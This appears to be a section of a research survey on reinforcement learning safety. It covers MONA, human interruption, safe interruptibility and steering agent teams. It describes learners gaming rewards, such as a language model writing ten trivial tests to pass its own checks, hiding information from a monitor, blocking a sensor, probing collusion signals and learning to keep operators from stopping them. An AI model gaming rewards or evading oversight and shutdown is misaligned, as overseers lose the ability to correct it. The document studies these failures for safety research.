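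Another remedy is to change the task. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), distinguish episodic tasks, which end at a goal or a failure, from continuing tasks, which go on indefinitely. If the robot returns to the start after each delivery, and the learner counts the praise it will get on the next trip, it no longer loses reward by finishing. With γ = 0.99 and +1 for every step, repeated deliveries are worth 100, compared with 24.6 for stepping back and forward.

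Knox and Stone tested this remedy in several studies with human trainers, reported in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2014). Converting simple tasks into continuing ones reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, which allowed a far-sighted version called VI-TAMER to learn successfully. But when the learner updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, the trainers' generosity caused trouble even in continuing tasks. Knox and Stone ran this test with more complex, real-world problems in mind, so the remedy may not carry over to such problems.

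### What a myopic learner needs from its trainer

With γ = 0, the trainer has to do the planning. If the trainer praises the robot only when it delivers the cup, the robot won't learn to drive to the kitchen. The trainer has to praise the first turn towards the kitchen because of what it will lead to.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested what happens when the feedback lacks this foresight. It compared TAMER with two other algorithms in a small simulated task, with ten runs of 150 attempts for each. When the feedback contained only the immediate reward of each action, TAMER did badly, while the other two learned to maximise the reward. TAMER also had difficulty with *advantage* feedback, which rates an action by how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour. The second result is less certain, because TAMER did well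 with advantage feedback in other experiments.

The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that TAMER learns quickly but eventually falls behind a conventional algorithm, and fails as environments become more complex. The survey links this partly to TAMER's myopia. Combining TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the fast early learning and adds the task reward. Myopic training therefore removes one degenerate solution, but the learner's success depends heavily on the trainer's foresight.

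### Feedback before training or throughout it

Trainers can judge only the behaviour they have seen, so the timing of their feedback matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a learner's behaviour. A neural network learned a reward that explained their choices, and the learner trained on that reward. People normally provided new comparisons throughout training.

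In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, and a program with access to the true reward replaced the human judges. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

A likely explanation is that the early clips showed a beginner who mostly missed the ball. The network can learn from such clips that returning the ball is good, but they contain few examples of the difference between a safe return and a winning one. Once the learner never misses, only that difference matters, and the network has received little feedback about it.

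The same could happen with a sub-skill. A judge who saw only the robot's first clumsy grasps could not have objected to pressing the gripper against the table, because the robot had not yet discovered that trick. In ILG-Learn, the teacher judges new attempts after every round of practice, so the teacher can also judge tricks that appear late.

### Approving one step at a time

In a newer method from Google DeepMind, the learner is myopic but the judge looks ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. One of them is Rohin Shah, who had earlier suggested giving sub-agents limited time and means. An ordinary learner chooses its action to maximise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With MONA, it maximises only

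r₁ + A,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and A is the *approval*, the judge's estimate of how much the current step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge has to make this estimate without seeing what the step actually leads to.

Approval serves the same purpose as the exit values in the two-door maze. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval A equals the return the best possible policy would earn from then on, the myopic learner also finds a best policy.

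MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn a high return that no single step could earn alone. Suppose one action weakens a test and a later action exploits the weakness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the later action also reinforces the earlier one. With MONA, training reinforces the earlier action only if that action itself earns reward or approval.

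Farquhar and colleagues express this with a causal diagram. The learner has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from an action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. In ordinary training, such paths pass through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current step. They still pass through the approval, so the learner has an incentive to influence the judge.

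MONA trains each step only on its own score. The process rewards for mathematics also scored single steps, but the learner maximised the sum of those scores.

### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first read a problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. A frozen copy of the model was told to judge whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem, so ten copies of one trivial test could still score well.

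Some invented numbers show why the two methods learn different things:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

An ordinary learner compares 0.80 with 1.09 and writes the trivial test. With MONA, the model compares 0.10 with 0.09 in the first step, so it writes thorough tests. In the second step, it writes the best program it can for those tests.

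In the experiment, the reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. An ordinary learner therefore lost little reward by writing poor tests, which may have made the exploit more attractive. The weight does not affect which tests MONA favours, because MONA never adds the two rewards together.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They measured real success with 10 to 20 hidden tests per problem. Gemini was already good at problems of this kind, so they made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this unusual starting point probably affected what the models tried.

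After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had produced better programs, but the ordinary learner's tests were already narrower than the MONA learner's. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary learner tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA learner also tested whole sentences, single letters and a space.

After about 500 steps, the ordinary learner was exploiting its tests heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. The MONA learner called Python's sorting function. A penalty of 0.002 points per character probably encouraged the ordinary learner to leave out that call, which saved eight characters, or 0.016 points. Later, the ordinary learner switched to programs that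 always returned the same value.

The ordinary learner earned more reward in training, but the MONA learner did better on the hidden tests. Both had the same judge and rewards, so the MONA learner did not have a better source of information. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the exploit appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The same pattern appeared in two other settings, one where the learner could hide forbidden information from a monitor and one where it could block a sensor. In a further test on the sensor task, MONA started from a policy that always used the exploit. It unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This supports the paper's claim that MONA changes what training reinforces, because a method that only steered the learner away from exploits at the start could not have done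 this.

### Where the preference for good tests came from

MONA removes an incentive to write trivial tests, but this doesn't by itself create an incentive to write good ones. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the model wouldn't write ten trivial tests anyway if the judge rewards only correctness, since trivial tests are correct and the easiest to write.

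Lindner replied that the model is unlikely to start with trivial tests, and MONA wouldn't push it towards them. But he thought the main reason was probably that the judge also favoured more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. His team had not run the experiment with a judge that rewarded only correctness. He considered the biased judge more realistic, because a person who can't evaluate tests properly will still find ten identical tests odd.

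This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows what the experiment shows. The judge's preference can't explain the difference between the methods, since both had the same judge, but it may explain why the MONA learner's tests were good enough to train on. Without that preference, the result would depend on the model's initial habits.

### What the judge has to foresee

MONA's protection depends on how the judge decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for judges to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. They expect it will often work better to predict how useful the step will be to the learner, because people can recognise a good plan they couldn't have made. Approval becomes less safe the more it depends on actual outcomes. If the judge ran the whole task in the real world and based the approval on the final reward, MONA would be the same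 as ordinary reinforcement learning.

One experiment tested a compromise in which a frozen model completed the task after each first step, and its result replaced a judge's prediction as the approval. The learner could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to steer the frozen model, and the exploit returned. In a system of orchestrators and sub-agents, freezing the other parts therefore doesn't make outcomes a safe basis for approval.

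In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected to myopic training, arguing that a judge's imagination can be fooled too. As Filan retold the argument in the interview, an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book, and the judge imagines how the book will continue. The finished book would be propaganda for AI, but the judge foresees only that it will sell well and approves of the paragraph. Training then reinforces the first step of a harmful plan.

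Lindner agreed that a policy of this kind could be optimal under MONA, but said training is much less likely to find it, because training improves a model through small changes and each change has to look better to the judge. The early steps of an exploit usually look strange to a person. Filan then described an AI chemist that accidentally makes a mildly intoxicating substance. The judge foresees feeling good and giving a high score later, so they approve the substance now, and each slightly stronger version earns more approval. Lindner had no argument against this case and said the important question is how likely such cases are.

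They agreed that MONA is at risk when a judge foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but not how the learner will get it. A judge who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step for that reason, and a judge who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will refuse. Lindner thinks people rarely foresee the reward without the method, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce this combination, since some traders might foresee the high reward without caring how it came about.

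Filan's other example applies directly to systems that delegate. In it, the AI proposes to hand a goal to another optimiser, such as a program, a company or a person. The judge can correctly predict that the optimiser will achieve the goal, but not how. An orchestrator does something similar when it gives a sub-agent a goal and leaves the method open. Lindner replied that a judge who approves of this is approving of the outcome in advance, which designers have to avoid. He said his team had no general answer for how to avoid it.

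Random mistakes seem less dangerous. In the sensor task, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval and let the learner look several steps ahead. Even with a lot of noise, the learner did the task properly, without using the exploit, over some range of horizons. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. It is still unknown whether people make systematic mistakes that reward the preparation for an exploit.

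The generosity that Knox and Stone found is a systematic error, but it should do little harm here if the judge is equally generous to every option. A preference for steps that merely sound impressive would be worse, because it would affect which step the learner chooses.

### What MONA may cost

A myopic learner can't learn a good plan if the judge sees no merit in its first step. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably not have found it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, missing such a move would only be a drawback. Where the reward is imperfect, a plan that no judge understands may be either excellent or an exploit, and MONA gives up the excellent plans along with the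 exploits.

MONA can still produce a policy that performs better than the judge. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, perfect training gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. Lindner gave a reason to expect more than a small improvement. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. He doesn't claim that MONA could match the best results ordinary training might achieve with a well-specified reward.

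Filan thought the Go example was less damaging than it sounds, because commentators who saw move 37 were puzzled but didn't dismiss it. He suggested training a Go program with approvals from a system that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner agreed this would be a good experiment. It would directly measure any performance lost by using MONA. The coding experiment couldn't do this because its reward was faulty and the MONA learner did better on the real task.

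A designer can also let the learner look a few steps ahead. This often improves performance, but it brings back exploits short enough to fit within the horizon. It doesn't always help, either. Lindner described a choice between two paths with rewards roughly like these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

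A learner that considers either one step or all three chooses the upper path. A learner that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and chooses the lower path, which gives the worst possible result. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon is always safer or that a longer one always performs better.

Judging also takes people's time. Lindner expects that good approvals will probably cost more than MONA saves in computation. But his team saw signs in some experiments that MONA learners explored more efficiently, because training reinforced good first steps early.

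### Exploits within a single step

MONA does nothing to stop a learner from exploiting its reward in a single step. In the coding experiment, a model could write thorough tests and then a program with a special case for each test, which would pass them all without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, though more often with ordinary training, and that the penalty for long programs discouraged it. Another single-step exploit is flattery, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear because they rate such answers highly.

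Lindner replied that these exploits are easier to find and fix. A judge checking one step faces fewer possible tricks than one checking ten, and a learner that can act for many steps may move into situations the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument. It works only if the designer makes each step small enough for the judge to evaluate accurately.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. For an AI system that does research, Lindner suggested judging its approach after perhaps an hour of work, instead of waiting a day for the result. In general, he would choose the longest step in which the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. Help from other AI systems, as in iterated amplification, might let a judge evaluate longer steps. But the method itself doesn't determine the right length, which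 will probably get shorter as systems become more capable.

Lindner pointed out that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA when it rewards each response separately. MONA would make more difference for agents that act many times before anyone evaluates the result. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. Companies have since released far more capable agents, so that advice may no longer hold.

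The evidence for such agents is thin. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer tasks took place on a small simulated grid. Lindner said the team had started with more complex settings, but that the agents of the time couldn't explore well enough to learn in them. He mainly hoped that later work would include a realistic test in which researchers try to build the best agent they can and compare different ways of approving its steps.

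The team also tested two separate learners that bid against each other in auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to collude and MONA to prevent it. The bidders tried several ways of colluding, including bids that secretly signalled how much they could pay, but settled on competing under both methods. The experiment therefore did not show whether MONA can stop separate learners from exploiting a reward together.

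## Interruption by a human or by a higher level

*Interruption* means stopping a part of the system before it would have stopped itself. It allows a judge who can't foresee where a step leads to watch what happens and step in in time. In a hierarchy, a manager can interrupt an option because a better one has become available, and a person can interrupt a learner because its behaviour looks dangerous or pointless. The manager relies on its estimates of future reward, while a person can also object to something the reward leaves out.

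### When a better option comes up

Suppose the fetching robot is driving to the kitchen when its owner puts the cup on a hallway shelf right beside the robot. The option "go to the kitchen" runs until the robot is in the kitchen. If the robot finishes that option and then comes back for the cup, it delivers the cup on the 22nd step. If it drops the option and starts "grasp" at once, it delivers the cup on the tenth. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9²¹, about 0.11, and switching is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39.

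Sutton and colleagues turned this comparison into a rule. At every step, the system compares Q, the return it expects if the current option continues, with V, the return it expects if the manager chooses again. If Q is smaller than V, it stops the option. They proved that

V′(s) ≥ V(s) for every state s,

where V(s) is the value of the manager's original policy and V′(s) is its value with interruptions. The improvement is strict wherever an interruption has some chance of happening.

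To see why, suppose the system interrupts one option and then never interrupts again. Nothing changes until the interruption, when the system exchanges an expected return of Q for the larger V. One interruption therefore can't lower the value. The same argument applies to every later option.

In one example from Sutton and colleagues, a learner crosses an open space using seven controllers, each of which drives straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruptions, the learner cuts the corners and needs 474, while the best possible path takes 425. In another example, a controller brings a moving mass to rest halfway to its target before a second one takes over. Reaching the target this way takes more than 200 steps, but only 121 if the system switches before the mass has braked. Sutton and colleagues say the improvement takes almost no extra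 work, because a system that has learned to choose options already has the estimates it needs.

The theorem assumes those estimates are correct. If they fluctuate during learning, a robot between two equally good doorways may turn towards one, then the other, and reach neither. The option-critic's stopping rule makes the same comparison between Q and V, and noise in the estimates gradually shortened the options.

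The values also have to measure the right thing. The manager estimates them from the task reward, so it can interrupt a "grasp" that has degenerated if it has a better option, but it can't detect an error in the task reward itself. In the boat race, a manager with perfect estimates of the flawed reward would interrupt "follow the course" as soon as power-ups came within reach, and this would be an improvement by the theorem's measure.

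### A person who blocks disastrous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether human intervention could let a learner master a task without a single disaster, even at the start of training. Their method has four steps:

1. The learner proposes an action, and a person sees it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be disastrous, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty.
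3. The program records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions, then takes over permanently.

The researchers set the Blocker to block in doubtful cases, since a false alarm matters less than a missed disaster. Two of them did the watching, for 4 to 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react. Atari games contain no real disasters, so they chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games:

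| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own barriers | Never happened |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not trained with, including one that had earned reward for entering the forbidden zone.

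For comparison, the researchers trained learners that received the penalty without the blocking. These caused far fewer disasters than learners without oversight, but never stopped entirely. In Pong, the disasters seem to continue because the learner forgets. While it avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no new experience of the penalty, and further training can gradually undo what it learned. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It attempted a forbidden action in about 1.2% of games. This fell to 0.3% when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices.

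In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed. A learner can earn more by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. The Blocker was supposed to prevent this degenerate solution, and an early version did at first. After 16 million frames, however, the learner learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples of that position to recognise it as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

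The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. But they could do this only because they had noticed the failure in videos. The failure had harmed nobody because it happened in a game.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows an attempted disaster, and N is the number of attempted disasters the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

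This took little human time because the beginner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, it tried only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from a learner that was already this careful would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The researchers also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. A learner of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all of them, so a person would have had to watch for at least a year.

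A learner that seldom makes mistakes is safer, but people must spend longer training the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner look for disasters early in training, possibly in a simulation. People could also rest while the learner is far from danger, but the program that decides when to call them back must never miss a new kind of danger.

They made the task easier by forbidding only outcomes that a last-moment action can prevent. In Pong, a person can see the paddle approaching the forbidden zone and move it away. Preventing a lost point is much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

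### Takeovers in robot and driving training

More recent work on physical robots aims to learn more from each intervention, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods. In HG-DAgger, a supervisor decides when to take control, and the robot learns to imitate the supervisor's actions. HIL-SERL stores a person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and trains on both sets. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be near-perfect as long as they step in when something is going wrong.

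People have taken a similar role in driving research. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites studies in which a human acts as a copilot or mentor to a driving program.

These methods generally rely on a person to watch the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy, though a person can still take over for safety. This should reduce the human labour that made *Trial without Error* hard to scale. It also brings back the problem of the Blocker, since a learned supervisor may miss a fault that a person would notice.

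RLIF's penalty teaches a robot to avoid interventions, and performing the task well should usually be the easiest way to do that. But if the operator can't see one side of the table, the robot can press its gripper against the table there without being penalized. The Road Runner learner found a similar gap in the Blocker's coverage.

### A learner that ignores being stopped

In some cases, the learner should learn nothing from an interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The operator wants the boxes carried in, but a robot that takes the shutdowns into account may stay indoors instead.

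Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot does one job per shift and γ is 0.9. Going outside earns nothing by itself, and carrying the box earns 1 on the next step, so the trip is worth 0.9. If the operator stops half of these trips, their average value falls to 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts by treating a shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, so the system records that the robot went back inside and earned nothing. If the system instead recorded that the robot had tried to carry a box and failed, any algorithm would learn that carrying boxes often fails.

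With this kind of record, the result depends on the learning rule. Q-learning updates its estimate for "go outside" towards

0 + 0.9 × (the best estimate available outside).

Even when the operator makes the robot go back, the best action outside is still carrying a box, with an estimate of 1. The target is therefore always 0.9, and the robot learns to go outside.

Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next. That estimate is 1 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, so the average target is 0.45 and the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by using the estimate for an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted it. They prove that, under standard conditions, both Q-learning and the modified Sarsa end up with a policy that would be optimal if no interruption happened again. They call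 this property *safe interruptibility*.

One of those conditions is that the robot keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always stopped the robot at the door would prevent it from learning what it could do outside. The robot therefore has to ignore the stop button occasionally, but less often as training continues. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, it obeys the button at time step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, this is about 78% at step 100 and 93% at step one million. The robot chooses again at random at every time step, so holding the button down soon stops it, but a robot at the top of a staircase may fall before then. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

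They also don't know whether every algorithm can easily be given this property, and they are unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses methods of this type, so the result doesn't automatically cover orchestrators and sub-agents.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward. If the warehouse robot also earned 1 for bringing in an empty box, it would still learn through Q-learning to bring in empty boxes, even if the operator stopped it a thousand times. Safe interruptibility removes the incentive to avoid the stop button, but it also prevents the operator from using the button to correct a degenerate solution. In *Trial without Error*, the operator can use interruptions to correct the learner, because the penalty applies to the action the learner proposed.

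### Interruptions among several learners

Interrupting one learner can also change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to drive too close, since the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. It has then learned to prevent Adam from interrupting his car, even though nobody ever interrupted Bob's. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

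Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a learner with the best policy for its environment. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and the learners may never settle on a stable set of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require instead that interruptions do not prevent exploration, and that their frequency does not affect how a learner updates its estimates after a given state and action.

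Whether learners meet this standard depends on what they observe. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. B chooses 0 in 80% of rounds, so A does best by choosing 0. An operator then forces B to choose 1 in half the rounds. B's share of zeros falls to 40%, so A learns to choose 1.

If A sees B's actions, it can keep a separate estimate for each pair of choices. The operator's interventions don't change what each pair earns: two zeros still earn 1, and a zero with a one still earns nothing. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners meet their standard when they use a rule such as Q-learning and explore enough. Learners that see only their own actions don't meet it, because they can't distinguish the operator's interference from a change in the environment. But tracking every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical as the number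 of learners grows.

Their repair for learners that see only their own actions is to signal every learner whenever someone interrupts any of them, and to leave those steps out of training. They prove that this works if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If it does, leaving out steps creates a new bias. Suppose a robot slips on half its trips down a ramp, and the operator interrupts it each time. Leaving out the interrupted steps removes every slip from the training data, so the ramp looks perfectly safe.

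Leaving out every step in which any agent is interrupted could also waste a lot of data in a large team. If an operator interrupts each of 100 agents independently in 2% of steps, only about 13% of steps involve no interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results for learners that store their estimates in tables. They warn that neural networks may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push them into, and leave that case to later work.

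### Who loses when someone stops a worker

None of these studies examined a manager with a worker below it, so any conclusion about a hierarchy is an inference. Suppose the manager values "go to the kitchen" at 0.40 and "go to the bedroom", which also has a cup, at 0.30. For a week, builders work in the hallway, and a person stops half of the robot's trips to the kitchen. If a stopped trip ends the attempt, the kitchen's average value falls to 0.20, and the manager learns to send the robot to the bedroom.

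Q-learning wouldn't protect the manager here. A manager that applies Q-learning to options treats each option as a single unit and learns only from the reward collected and the state where the option ended. The stop has already changed that state, so the manager would learn that orders to go to the kitchen often fail. It would lose task reward and change its behaviour. A worker that applies Q-learning to single steps and records the forced action would learn nothing from the stops in the long run, so it would carry on as before.

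This corrects the wrong level if the worker is at fault. If a person stops the robot because it drives recklessly and the manager responds by avoiding the kitchen, the worker would drive just as recklessly to the bedroom. A penalty in the worker's sub-reward would be more useful, and the manager would need a signal that the order itself was reasonable.

Leaving stopped orders out of the manager's training would probably distort its estimates. Suppose a trip takes either 10 steps or 40, with equal probability, and someone has a 5% chance of stopping the robot at each step. About 60% of the short trips and 13% of the long ones finish. The true average is 25 steps, but the finished trips average only about 15, so the manager would underestimate the distance to the kitchen. El Mhamdi and colleagues' repair is therefore safer for single steps than for whole orders. Sutton and colleagues' methods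 for learning about an option from its individual steps, rather than from complete runs, might help.

A stop would also affect each of the repairs for a half-trained worker differently. HIRO would probably replace the order in the manager's memory with one for somewhere nearer, so the stop would discourage the manager less from choosing the kitchen. Levy and colleagues' tests would store a penalty for an order that the worker could have carried out if not stopped. In a team like Moonshot's, the orchestrator would presumably lose part of its bonus for completed sub-tasks when a sub-agent was stopped. While that bonus lasted, the orchestrator might learn to avoid sub-tasks that people tend to stop, including useful ones.

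### Steering a team of agents

A person supervising a team of language models may want to change part of the work without ending it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* discusses this as *steerability*, a property described by the AI company Anthropic. The supervisor should be able to inspect an unfinished run, intervene at a particular point and have the rest of the run adjust sensibly.

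According to the survey, a badly placed intervention can fail either because the system goes back to what it was doing or because agents further along continue with assumptions that the intervention made false. For example, if a supervisor corrects a budget figure that an orchestrator has already passed to ten sub-agents, each sub-agent that used the old figure has to revise its work, and the others should be able to carry on.

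The survey found no paper in its pool that makes steerability a goal of reinforcement learning. The closest work treats steerability as interface design. It also found no method that trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The systems it covers stop at a fixed limit or when an outside signal, such as a check of the answer, ends the run. The survey suggests giving the orchestrator a "stop" action and training it on a reward that subtracts a penalty for further work.

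This is weaker evidence than a finding about the whole field, because the pool has 84 selected entries, one person assigned the labels, and the search ended on 4 May 2026. Companies may also train for steerability without publishing it. Still, the survey specifically covered research on training teams of language models, so the absence suggests little public work existed at that point.

Training for steerability would need examples of interventions and a measure of whether the team responded well. Rewarding only the final answer might teach the team to work around a mistaken correction, or to finish the important work before anyone could intervene. Rewarding it for following every correction would teach it to follow bad ones too.

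### When a stop prevents a degenerate solution

An interruption can prevent harm only if someone recognises the fault early enough. A gripper that presses against a table is easy to spot, and an operator can stop it before it does much damage. A robot riding in circles is harder to spot, because each movement looks normal and the fault appears only after a lap or two. In the two-door maze, the robot leaves the room as its designer intended, so an observer would need to know the distances to see that it had chosen the wrong door. A language model that invents the numbers in a report may seem to be working normally until someone checks them.

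Klissarov and colleagues count readable skills among the benefits of hierarchy, and such skills can help with this. But a person who sees only "grasp: complete" has no reason to stop a gripper that has triggered its sensor without grasping the object. To catch the failure, they have to look at what happened inside the skill, which requires much more of the close monitoring that was so labor-intensive in *Trial without Error*.

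The stop also has to change what the system learns, or someone has to keep stopping it indefinitely. A safely interruptible learner returns to its old behaviour as soon as the operator leaves. A penalty can change the behaviour, but the Pong learners kept attempting forbidden actions despite it, so the Blocker had to stay. Myopic training with approval has an advantage when a fault takes several steps to prepare, because it can withhold reinforcement from the preparation. A stop at the last step prevents the harm but may leave the earlier steps almost unchanged.

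Penalizing the learner for being stopped gives it a reason to avoid the person as well as the fault, but without a penalty it isn't corrected. The best choice probably depends on why the person intervened. If it was raining or builders were in the way, the learner shouldn't learn from the stop. If the learner was cheating, it should receive a penalty, preferably at the level where the cheating happened. A stop button by itself doesn't record the reason. Saunders and colleagues suggested asking people to explain what made an action disastrous, mainly so that the Blocker could learn from fewer examples. In a hierarchy, the same explanation could help determine which level, if any, should learn from the interruption.
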